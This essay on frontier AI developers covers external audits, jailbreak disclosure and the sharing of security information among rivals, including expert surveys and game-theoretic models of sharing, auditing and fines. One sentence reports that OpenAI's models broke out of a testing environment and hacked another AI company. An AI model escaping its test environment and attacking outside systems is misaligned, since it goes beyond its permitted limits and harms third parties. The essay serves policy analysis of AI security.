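# External scrutiny and the sharing of security information among frontier AI developers

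## What external scrutiny and security information sharing are

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build AI models at or near the most capable level. In external scrutiny, people whom a developer does not employ examine its models, security or management. In industry sharing, developers give one another security information (knowledge of vulnerabilities, attacks, threats and incidents), either directly or through a common body.

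*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on 50 things that leading AI companies might do. One statement in the survey called for external scrutiny to rise "in proportion to the capabilities of their models". Another called on companies to "share threat intelligence and information about security incidents with each other". Only the statement on scrutiny called for an increase over time as models improve. The survey did not ask whether either practice would help or hinder the other.

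External scrutiny and industry sharing seem likely to affect each other, because both draw on the same knowledge. An assessor, meaning any outside body that examines a developer, may find a flaw that rival developers also need to hear about. If a developer writes up a breach for its rivals, an assessor, a regulator or a court may later ask to see the document. Economists call two measures complements if more of one raises the value or amount of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers the value or amount of the other. Scrutiny and sharing could be either, and which they are may depend on the kind of information and the kind of scrutiny.

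### The two measures in practice

Some assessors have no more access than a paying customer, such as researchers who use ordinary accounts to try to get past a model's safeguards. Companies also hire red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weak points, and run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Government institutes in the UK and the US test some models before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit these institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

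Brundage's group wants more demanding scrutiny, in which independent experts check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence. Most assessors today work from public information and public products. Developers that grant inside access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely learn. Several members of the group work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in what they propose.

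One argument for sharing security information across the industry is that few companies hold it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) says that a failure one developer discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens to them too. It also argues that speed matters more than in most industries, because a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months. Developers have argued for sharing as well. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and their remedies, modelled on how software companies already handle security flaws.

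### Three kinds of security information

Security information may concern a model and its safeguards, the developer's own computer systems, or someone else's software. What a company risks by sharing it, and who benefits, depends on which of these it concerns.

The best-known flaws in models are jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to give help its developer has tried to block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Only the developer can repair the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it can usually do so once it knows of the problem; Google has said such repairs take long-term work across several disciplines.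 If the technique leaks before the repair, it endangers the public, because anyone can use it to seek instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a repair by one developer can leave its rivals' users exposed.

Weaknesses and breaches in a developer's own systems include stolen passwords, disloyal employees and gaps in the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can fix most of these itself. If information about them leaks, it endangers the developer first, by showing intruders how to get in, and then the people whose data the developer holds. The risk to everyone else depends on what an intruder could steal. Gekker and colleagues expect foreign intelligence services to target model weights, which represent billions of dollars of research and may confer geopolitical advantage.

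Sometimes the security weakness is in a supplier's systems. In the spring of 2026, Mercor, which provides training data to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, and that the breach may have exposed how leading companies train their models. None of the three could repair Mercor's systems, but each had reason to want to know what the others had found. A developer's own reporting channel may not help in such cases. Anthropic's *Responsible disclosure policy*, for example, excludes systems that a supplier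 owns or runs, and directs researchers to the supplier's procedure.

Incidents at a developer can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

AI developers have a newer concern, which is finding and reporting flaws in other people's software. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude models to find and report 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629. Fixing such a flaw falls to the software's maintainers, who often use a patch that the finder suggests. If details of the flaw leak, everyone who runs the software is at risk until they install a patch.

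That is why people who find flaws tell maintainers first and the public later. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days before the company shares details of serious flaws publicly with defenders, and 45 days for less serious ones, or sooner if a patch comes out. For flaws reported before that date, the limit is 90 days. Anthropic normally withholds full technical details until 30 days after the patch. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out the company's rules for reporting flaws to vendors and maintainers. Telling a rival AI developer does little to get such software fixed, though the rival may well be running it.

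### Sharing, reporting and publishing

A developer can send security information to other developers, to an authority or to the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing from reporting much as the table below does. The Forum is an industry body whose member companies agreed in March 2025 to exchange some of this information. Its definition of sharing extends beyond industry to researchers, governments and civil society.

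| | Industry sharing | Incident reporting | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Back and forth between developers | One way, from developer to authority | One way, from developer, assessor or finder |
| Timing | Continuous, often before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition, within a deadline | Usually after a fix or an agreed delay |
| Recipient | Other developers, directly or through a common body | A government body or other designated authority | Anyone, attackers included |

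The same jailbreak could be reported through all three channels: to rival developers on the day it is discovered, to a regulator if someone uses it to cause a defined kind of harm, and to the public once the affected companies have fixed their models. People often fail to distinguish the channels. For example, another statement that Schuett and colleagues put to their experts is that companies should report accidents and near misses both to state bodies and to other AI companies.

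The Frontier Model Forum objects to mixing voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting. If taking part in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, it argues, companies will sensibly limit what they tell the group. It would have companies share near misses and early warning signs voluntarily, and require reports only for events above a clear threshold. The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so its preference for narrow reporting duties is unsurprising, though its worry could still be sound.

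### What "more scrutiny" can mean

Scrutiny can increase in at least four ways, and it can increase in one without increasing in the others, although the word "level" suggests a single scale.

An assessor who once saw only the public product may later be allowed to examine the model's internals, its training records and the minutes of the meetings that approved the model, and to interview staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by this depth of access, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

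Assessors can examine developers more frequently. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

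Under the same proposal, a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get an assessor's full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for published statistics on how often and how badly outsiders break each model's safeguards, and how long the developer takes to respond.

A bad finding may have no consequences for a developer, or it may lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a government contract, an insurance policy or the right to release a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a severe case, in which an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic then opened a channel through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing a confidentiality agreement, and those who report them may also tell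 other affected companies. Anthropic kept stricter terms in its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, which is plausible but based on one episode at one company.

Forms of external scrutiny can combine access, publication and penalties in different ways. A developer can give an assessor deep access to its training records under strict secrecy, with nothing published. A legislature can attach fines to what companies disclose about themselves without giving outsiders any more access. We can therefore learn little about secret inspections from a study of fines, or the reverse.

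### How scrutiny could change sharing

Fear of punishment is the most familiar reason to expect less sharing. People say and write less when they think others will use their words against them, which is known as a chilling effect. In a 2024 passage quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, legal scholars warned that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer cannot share information that it never recorded or deliberately avoided looking for. The warning leaves open whether developers under threat of penalties really record less or only word their records more carefully.

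Leaks would be a worry even if nobody were ever punished. Every assessor with inside access is another party that could leak information about an unrepaired flaw. Gekker and colleagues raise the same problem for sharing systems, which would become targets because they would hold information about many companies' weaknesses in one place. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It is an open question whether a developer that has let assessors in will share less with its rivals to limit its total exposure.

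External assessments and information sharing also both take staff time. A security engineer who spends the week answering an assessor's questions cannot spend it writing warnings for other companies. Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software suggests how scarce skilled labour can be. By November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, and Anthropic identifies human review as the step that limits the pace. Evidence from other industries might settle whether assessments compete with sharing for the same few people or lead companies to hire more of them.

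Confidentiality terms that restrict onward disclosure, the passing of information beyond the party that first received it, could block sharing even when everyone involved is willing. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty for jailbreaks may not disclose their findings, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's terms are similar. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone bound by such terms may warn another company whose models have the same flaw. Some terms have been loosened, as when partners in Project Glasswing, a programme built around Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, gained permission to pass findings on. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes the change as consistent with what regulators had been urging in private. How often do such terms keep a finding from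 a developer that needs it?

Scrutiny could also increase sharing, most simply by uncovering flaws that a developer would otherwise not know to warn others about. But a discovery adds to industry sharing only if somebody passes it on, so it is important to check what happens to findings after the developer has fixed its own systems.

Assessors might also check that companies share honestly. Any pool of shared information invites free-riding, in which a company takes what others contribute and offers nothing itself. Rivals cannot easily catch a free-rider, since they do not know what it knows. An assessor with access to a company's incident records could compare them with what the company has told the group. Cryptography is a partial substitute for this access. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report to a maintainer, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that does not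 reveal the finding but lets outsiders check the details against it later. A hash can show that a company has not altered a finding it listed, but checking that it listed every finding requires access to its records. It is unclear whether companies would contribute more if they expected such a check, or would keep less detailed records so that the assessor had less to compare.

Finally, assessors could carry lessons between companies. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor who works with several developers to notice patterns that no single developer can see, and to spread good defences from the more advanced developers to the less advanced. Of the hoped-for benefits, this one conflicts most directly with the confidentiality terms, because an auditor who has seen the same mistake at two companies has usually promised each of them not to disclose it. How much an auditor can share without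 breaking that promise, and whether developers would still speak freely to an auditor who shared it, depend on contracts and trust as much as on security.

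## What experts say about the two measures

Experts polled on AI safety strongly favour both external scrutiny and the sharing of security information among developers. The clearest figures come from a survey by Schuett and colleagues, which ran from April 26 to May 8, 2023. They invited 92 people they considered leading experts, and 51 replied. Twenty-five said they worked at an AI company, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

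Respondents rated each statement about what "AGI labs" should do from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The term covered companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, along with Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. The statements on sharing security information, scrutiny by rival companies and notifying rivals were among the optional ones, so only 38 or 39 people answered each. The means exclude "I don't know" answers.

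| "AGI labs should ..." | Mean, all | Mean, company staff | Mean, others | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 98% | 2% |
| "report accidents and near misses to appropriate state actors and other AGI labs" | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 96% | 2% |
| "increase the level of external scrutiny in proportion to the capabilities of their models" | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 94% | 2% |
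| "share threat intelligence and information about security incidents with each other" | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.46 | 92% | 0% |
| "notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models" | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 73% | 10% |
| "allow researchers from other labs to scrutinize powerful models before deployment" | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 59% | 15% |
| "notify other labs before deploying powerful models" | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 42% | 13% |

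(The two sector columns leave out a few respondents, such as those who withheld their sector.)

The experts agreed with almost every statement. Statements scored 1.39 on average, so the scores for increasing external scrutiny and for sharing security information are only a little above average. The two scores differ by 0.09, about the standard error of either one, so the difference isn't evidence that the experts valued one measure more than the other. Schuett's team suspects that abstract wording raised agreement. People who wanted quite different kinds of scrutiny could all have agreed that it should increase.

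Company staff and outsiders gave nearly the same scores to audits, increasing external scrutiny and sharing security information. They differed most over letting rivals' researchers examine a model, which company staff rated at 1.22, academics at 0.33 and people from civil society at 0.17. Company staff were also less keen than the others on notifying governments before a launch. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the comparison on rivals' researchers is weak evidence at most because it rests on 18 company staff and 12 others.

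### Why rivals scored low

Nobody disagreed with the statement on sharing security information, so the low scores for notifying rivals and for letting them examine models probably don't reflect a general reluctance to tell competitors anything.

The statement on notifying other labs concerns launches. A company can use news of an attack to defend itself, but it may respond to news of a competitor's launch by hurrying its own. Two other statements in the survey, on notifying governments and people whom a model would harm before a launch, also scored only 0.9. Some of the limited support therefore seems to be about advance notice itself, whoever receives it.

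Many respondents were indifferent or unsure about notifying other labs. 29% neither agreed nor disagreed and 16% did not know, together slightly more than the 42% who agreed. Schuett and colleagues wonder whether some respondents thought notification infeasible. They also suggest that companies may already do it, since OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. The shared date is weak evidence, because either company could have heard a rumour. One respondent wanted companies to also tell each other the size of their computing clusters and their training plans, so that none would misjudge the others' capabilities.

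Concerns about competition law may explain some of the disagreement. At a workshop that Schuett's team held during the survey, participants listed antitrust among the obstacles to practices that require companies to cooperate. But exchanging security information also requires cooperation and drew no disagreement, so antitrust is at best part of the explanation.

Scrutiny by rivals differs because it lets a competitor look inside an unreleased product. Company staff liked the idea most, which would be surprising if trade secrets were the main worry. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the company staff who let Schuett's team publish their names include several safety researchers at Google DeepMind, who might welcome a visiting colleague more readily than the company's lawyers would.

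I find it more plausible that outsiders doubted rivals' independence.

Respondents outside the companies gave third-party audits 1.82 and examination by rivals 0.25, a gap of 1.57 points, compared with about 0.6 among company staff. Outsiders may also have feared that rivals would copy whatever they saw, but Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so the scores cannot confirm this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted some version of examination by rivals, testing each other's models in 2025.

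### Support depends on the risk

Experts in a later survey favoured sharing security information most for some risks and audits most for others. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk drawn from the EU's AI Act. The sample included specialists in infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination as well as AI safety. Only a quarter of the 303 people approached replied, and just six respondents worked in industry.

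The table gives the share who agreed that each measure would be effective, with the share who strongly agreed in brackets.

| Risk | Safety incident reports and security information sharing | Third-party audits before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack | 91% (58%) | 79% (34%) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 91% (58%) | 87% (43%) |
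| Harm to democratic processes | 72% (36%) | 62% (29%) |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 70% (33%) | 79% (46%) |

Reporting and sharing did best against cyberattacks and weapons, where a prompt warning may let others block the same attack. Audits did better on bias, perhaps because an assessor can test a model for it before release, while a company would learn little about its own model from another company's warning.

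Uuk and colleagues combined industry sharing with incident reporting in a single measure, defined as disclosing incidents, near misses and security threats to "relevant stakeholders". An expert who wanted a confidential channel between developers would have given the same answer as one who wanted compulsory reports to a regulator. The 91% is therefore only a rough upper limit for sharing between companies. The 2023 survey asked about such sharing alone, so it is the better guide despite its smaller sample.

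Respondents' written comments were favourable but conditional. Many compared incident reporting to the systems used in aviation. Several wanted reports to be timely and to include near misses, and some thought companies would need clear procedures and incentives to report. One warned of information overload. On audits, experts noted the lack of standard evaluation methods and the need for independent, competent assessors. Some thought audits alone would not be enough for complex or long-term risks, and others doubted that auditors would spot biases or slowly developing dangers. Only about 2% thought either measure technically infeasible.

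These reservations concern how well each measure would work. Uuk and colleagues list recurring themes for the two measures, and a fear that audits would make companies less willing to share security information is not among them.

### Could the surveys have found a conflict?

That silence means little, because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Under those assumptions, a company cannot respond to an audit by sharing less, since the law requires it to share and it does so properly. The instruction made sense for comparing the measures at their best, but it also ruled out the behaviour that would make scrutiny and sharing substitutes.

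Schuett's respondents had no such instruction, but they rated each statement separately, so someone who expected audits to discourage sharing could still have strongly agreed that companies should do both. Respondents could also have agreed that a company should share information without expecting it to do so.

Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to pick the ten measures that would work best in combination. Respondents chose audits most often (64%), followed by incident reporting and sharing (55%). Both measures had also ranked near the top when experts rated each measure separately. By contrast, giving vetted researchers access to models ranked lower in the combinations than in the separate ratings. Uuk and colleagues think such a drop might mean that a measure adds less once others are in place, but they caution that respondents may simply have been inconsistent.

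Each expert had ten slots, so nobody had to choose between audits and sharing. The percentages correspond to 49 people who picked audits and 42 who picked reporting and sharing, so between 15 and 42 of the 76 picked both. The published totals do not include the exact overlap. If the two choices were unrelated, about 27 people would be expected to pick both. A much higher number would suggest that experts see the measures as complementary, and a much lower one that they see them as alternatives. Even so, the overlap would reflect only what experts believe about combining the measures, and few of these experts had the job of deciding what a company tells its rivals.

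The 2023 workshop produced the most direct expert comments on how the two measures might interact. Participants named the risk of lawsuits over disclosed information as an obstacle, and asked how outsiders could examine models without exposing sensitive information. But some suggested that an outside auditor could voice concerns more freely than others could, which would make the industry more transparent. The workshop had 21 participants besides Schuett's team. Their comments are useful as hypotheses, but they did not vote on them, and the notes do not record how many held each view.

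### Since the surveys

Both surveys predate much of what developers now do. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI had announced a plan for third-party model audits, but found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited Anthropic's safety framework with commitments to third-party audits, but criticized leading companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that developers could still heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used non-public information. Experts who endorsed "third-party audits" in 2023 may have meant something more independent than these assessments.

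Sharing has also changed. Chris Meserole, who took part in the 2023 survey while at the Brookings Institution, later joined the Frontier Model Forum. In testimony in June 2026, he described the Forum's private channel for sharing information about frontier capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats (Meserole, 2026). Outsiders know little about how well such arrangements work. In *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute found that the details of how companies had implemented and used the Forum's sharing agreement were unclear.

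Written commitments can be vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments. The framework mentions the Forum and the US government as sources of advice but doesn't specify what OpenAI would tell them. The grade applies to the written framework, and OpenAI may share more in practice than it has promised.

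More recent expert studies have not always covered these measures. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Policy Delphi conducted in mid-2024 with 29 European AI experts, few of them from industry. A Policy Delphi surveys experts in repeated rounds to find where they disagree. This one covered broader questions, such as gaps in EU regulation, citizen participation, global cooperation and industrial policy. The method would also suit the question of scrutiny and sharing well. Researchers could ask security staff and company lawyers what they would tell a rival about a breach, then ask what they would say if an assessor were going to read the message.

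## Economic models of sharing and auditing

Economists have modeled what a company would tell a rival by assuming that each firm does whatever benefits it most. These models can show what conditions must hold for firms to share information, but not how often those conditions hold.

Suppose that in every period, two developers each learn something about security that the other could use. Sharing it lowers the sender's payoff by 2, through staff time, embarrassment and the risk of a leak, and raises the recipient's by 5. The table gives one developer's payoff under these invented numbers.

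| | Rival shares | Rival conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shares | 3 | -2 |
| Developer conceals | 5 | 0 |

A developer's payoff is 2 higher if it conceals security information than if it shares it, whatever its rival does. In a single round of this prisoner's dilemma, both developers therefore conceal and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had shared.

### Free-riding

Firms may not share security information even when sharing is free for the sender. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share. A firm's own spending lowers its chance of a breach, as does its partner's spending to the extent that the partner shares what it learns, but each extra dollar helps less than the last. Each firm minimises the sum of its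 security spending and its expected loss from a breach.

Gordon and colleagues first assume that an outside body enforces sharing. In the simplest version of their model, a dollar's worth of effort shared by another firm protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. If two firms would each spend 10 alone, and each must share half of what it learns, each spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other. Both keep their original level of protection at two-thirds of the cost.

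If one firm stops sharing, its partner loses the help and goes back to spending 10. The firm that stopped still receives half the benefit of that 10, so it can cut its own spending by 1.67, to 5. The partner gets nothing in return for sharing, so it has no reason to continue. Gordon and colleagues prove that when firms choose for themselves how much to share, the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm would change on its own) is for neither to share anything.

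Enforced sharing always lowers the firms' total costs in this model, but it doesn't always make their systems safer. In one numerical example, a firm that stands to lose 100 from a breach cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits, because it saves 0.14 while its expected loss rises by only about 0.009. If thieves took the weights of a frontier model, much of the loss could fall on outsiders, who get none of the saving.

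As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing group for its partner's actual losses from breaches, and paying it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then care about its partner's security as much as its own. The group would have to verify the losses, and everyone would need to know how each firm's spending affects its risk. An outside assessor could help with verification, but stolen model weights would be hard to price.

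Competition for customers may give firms a reason to share. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modelled competing firms whose security spending and sharing affect both their costs and demand for their products. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, explain that sharing may raise customers' confidence in a firm that they believe is working to secure its systems. If this effect is strong enough, a firm that spends or shares more leads its competitor to do the same. Sharing and spending are then complements, whereas in the model of Gordon and colleagues a firm that receives information spends less.

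In the two-developer example, a developer that gains more than 2 in extra business by sharing will share without any threat. But its customers have to know that it shares, and frontier developers exchange security information in private. An assessor who could confirm that a developer shares with its rivals would let customers reward it for doing so, though customers might also leave if they learned how many flaws it had to report.

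### Audits and fines

If customers don't reward sharing, an authority can fine developers that conceal flaws. If an assessor catches a concealed flaw with probability p and the fine is 10, concealing costs 10p on average. Sharing costs 2, so a developer shares once p reaches 0.2.

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) analyses laws that require firms to report breaches to an authority, which uses the reports to advise other firms. If an auditor catches a firm concealing a breach, the firm bears the disclosure cost q as well as the fine S. With a probability p of being caught, concealment has an expected cost of p(q + S), so the firm reports once p reaches q/(q + S). If the fine is five times the disclosure cost, this threshold is 0.167, slightly lower than the 0.2 that would apply if the firm bore only the fine. Without audits, the law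 has no effect however large the fine is, because no firm ever pays it.

Enforcing such a law can require many audits. If disclosure costs a firm as much as the fine, auditors must check half of all firms. Laube and Böhme note that Germany had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, which would mean over 40,000 audits in each period. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an authority could audit them all, but finding what they had concealed would be harder. Laube and Böhme assume that an audit uncovers every breach. If an assessor examines every developer but finds only one in ten concealed flaws, p is 0.1, half of what the example requires.

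Auditors in this model also cannot tell whether a firm concealed a breach or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20% of their own breaches, which they consider optimistic. A firm that reports everything it knows will therefore still pay some fines. With the example's numbers and an audit probability of 16.7%, this costs an honest developer 0.4 per breach on average. A fine of 100 would let the authority cut the audit probability to 2%. The honest developer would still pay 0.4 per breach on average, but it would pay in rare, very large fines for breaches it had not noticed, which few people would think fair.

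Laube and Böhme conclude that audits can leave society worse off even when they make firms report breaches. Mandatory reporting works best when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs firms little, the authority gives useful advice, and firms detect most of their own breaches. Their analysis overstates the social cost of audits by counting fines as a loss, although fines only transfer money, and understates it by omitting the cost of running the audits.

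Assessors also need a reason to keep looking hard. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that choose whether to invest in good tools and staff, and AI companies that observe this choice before deciding how safely to behave. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator good enough to deter misconduct has nothing to catch and loses its income. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. Paying assessors for each concealed flaw they caught would create the same problem, since p would tend to fall once it was high enough to deter concealment. The simulated market had 50 regulators and 50 companies, far more than the frontier has, but a single assessor paid per catch would have the same incentive.

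### Why a developer might stop looking

Suppose that a shared report can also get its sender into trouble, perhaps because a regulator or a plaintiff obtains it, and that this enforcement costs the sender 4 on average. Sharing now costs 6 in total, so p must reach 0.6 before a developer prefers it to concealment. An assessor who catches three concealed flaws in ten was good enough before and now falls well short. (If a developer that the assessor catches concealing must bear the same 6 on top of the fine, the threshold is 0.375.)

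Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give two reasons for an authority to encourage self-reporting. The authority saves the effort of detecting people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. But the penalty for reporting has to be low enough that concealment isn't cheaper. If the assessor detects concealment with probability p = 0.4, a developer that conceals expects to pay 4. Sharing already costs the developer 2, so the penalty for what it reports can be at most 2. The authority has to be more lenient about what developers report when the assessor is weaker.

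People usually know what they have done, but a developer has to search for its security flaws and can choose not to. Suppose for simplicity that there is a flaw, that a search costs 1 and will find it, and that fixing it is worth 4 to the developer. Sharing the report costs 2. If shared reports don't lead to enforcement, a developer that searches, fixes the flaw and shares its report gains 1 (4 - 1 - 2). If they do, enforcement costs it another 4 and it loses 3 (4 - 1 - 2 - 4). The table compares its options in the case with enforcement.

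| Developer's choice | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, fix and share | -3 | -3 | -3 |
| Look, fix and conceal | 2 | -1 | -4 |
| Don't look, if only knowing concealment brings a fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't look, if ignorance brings the same fine | -1 | -4 | -7 |

If the fine applies only to flaws that the developer knew about, the developer does best to look for flaws and conceal them until p reaches 0.3, and to stop looking beyond that. It never shares what it finds. Increasing scrutiny (p) from 0.1 to 0.4 stops the developer from fixing a flaw that it would otherwise have fixed in secret, and its rival still doesn't learn of the flaw. Avoiding this would require enforcement to cost the developer no more than 1, so that looking and sharing at least broke even.

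In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) study firms that check their own compliance with environmental rules. Commentators had suggested that firms did this too rarely because they feared others would use the findings against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico distinguish a firm's incentive to look for problems from its incentive to fix them, show that conventional remedies fail to provide both, and propose making fines depend on how hard the firm investigated.

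Firms had some reason to fear that their own audits would be used against them. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes firms that faced significant fines for violations they had found in self-audits and corrected, and that regulators might never have detected. Several American states responded by keeping confidential self-audit documents out of court. Others proposed immunity for firms that reported and corrected their violations. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a policy on incentives for self-policing, which some regarded as only a partial step.

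In the example, both of the states' remedies would reduce the enforcement cost of 4. But if the secrecy rule also kept the documents from assessors, p would fall, and a developer could safely look, fix and conceal. The public would still be better off than if the developer didn't look.

Another solution, shown in the last row of the table, is to fine developers for flaws they should have found. A developer then always does better by looking, and it shares once p reaches 0.6. Laube and Böhme's audits work this way, since auditors penalise any unreported breach. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), they conclude that firms under a duty to share invest too much in detecting breaches and too little in preventing them, although some enforcement practices may shift the priority back to prevention. This result differs from the claim that penalties discourage looking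 because the two assume different rules about whether firms are penalised for problems they did not find.

Fining developers for flaws they missed also has drawbacks. The assessor must find those flaws itself, which is harder than finding an incident report in a developer's files, and some fines will fall on developers that searched carefully. Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal would spare those developers if an assessor could judge their effort. At a frontier developer, this would require inside access to examine its test logs, security staffing and decisions about what not to test. A developer might still run thousands of easy tests to look diligent.

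### Repeated sharing and retaliation

Frontier developers deal with one another repeatedly, so a developer that conceals information now may receive none from the others later. How much this matters depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. δ is close to 1 for a patient firm that expects the arrangement to last, and lower for a firm that is impatient or expects the arrangement to end.

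Suppose that both developers share until one of them notices that the other has concealed something, after which neither shares again. Each act of concealment has a probability d of coming to the rival's notice. If both always share, each gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 - δ) in total. A developer that conceals once saves 2. With probability d it loses all future sharing, which is worth 3δ/(1 - δ) today. It therefore keeps sharing if

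d × 3δ/(1 - δ) ≥ 2.

Multiplying both sides by 1 - δ gives 3dδ ≥ 2 - 2δ, and so

δ ≥ 2/(2 + 3d).

For developers to keep sharing, their discount factor must be at least 0.77 if rivals notice one concealment in five, but only 0.4 if rivals notice every one. Better detection therefore lets less patient developers keep sharing without fines.

These thresholds assume that no one ever makes a false accusation. If honest sharing looks like concealment in one round out of twenty, the arrangement will last twenty rounds on average and then end for good, even though neither side has cheated. Naghizadeh and Liu allow for such errors in a model with any number of firms. An independent monitor, which could be a government, a research group or a well-meaning hacker, judges how fully each firm has shared its information and publishes its verdicts. They prove that sufficiently patient firms can sustain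 almost full sharing even when the monitor makes mistakes.

They also show how the penalties could work with two firms. If the monitor suspects only one firm, that firm's future payoff falls and the other's rises by the same amount. If it suspects both or neither, their payoffs don't change. The necessary penalty equals the cost of sharing divided by the difference between the monitor's rate of correct accusations and its rate of false ones. With a sharing cost of 2, the necessary penalty is 2.35 if the monitor catches 90% of concealment and wrongly accuses 5% of honest firms, but 5 if it catches 60% and wrongly accuses 20%. A more accurate monitor therefore allows a sharing group to use smaller penalties.

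Firms can also sustain sharing without a monitor if there are at least three of them. Each firm judges whether the others are disclosing fully and reports its view on a common platform. A firm's report affects only how the group treats others, so the firm gains nothing by lying. These proofs show that sharing can last once firms expect it. However, a group in which nobody shares or expects others to share is also in equilibrium, and the theorems don't show how such a group could start sharing.

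### When scrutiny and sharing are complements

An assessor who makes concealment easier to notice may also make sharing reports riskier. Let k be the enforcement cost to a developer of sharing a report. Sharing then costs 2 + k per round, and mutual sharing is worth 3 - k per round, so sharing can be sustained only if the discount factor is at least (2 + k)/(2 + k + d(3 - k)).

| Chance that a rival notices concealment | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
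|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 | Never |
| d = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.89 | Never |
| d = 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Never |

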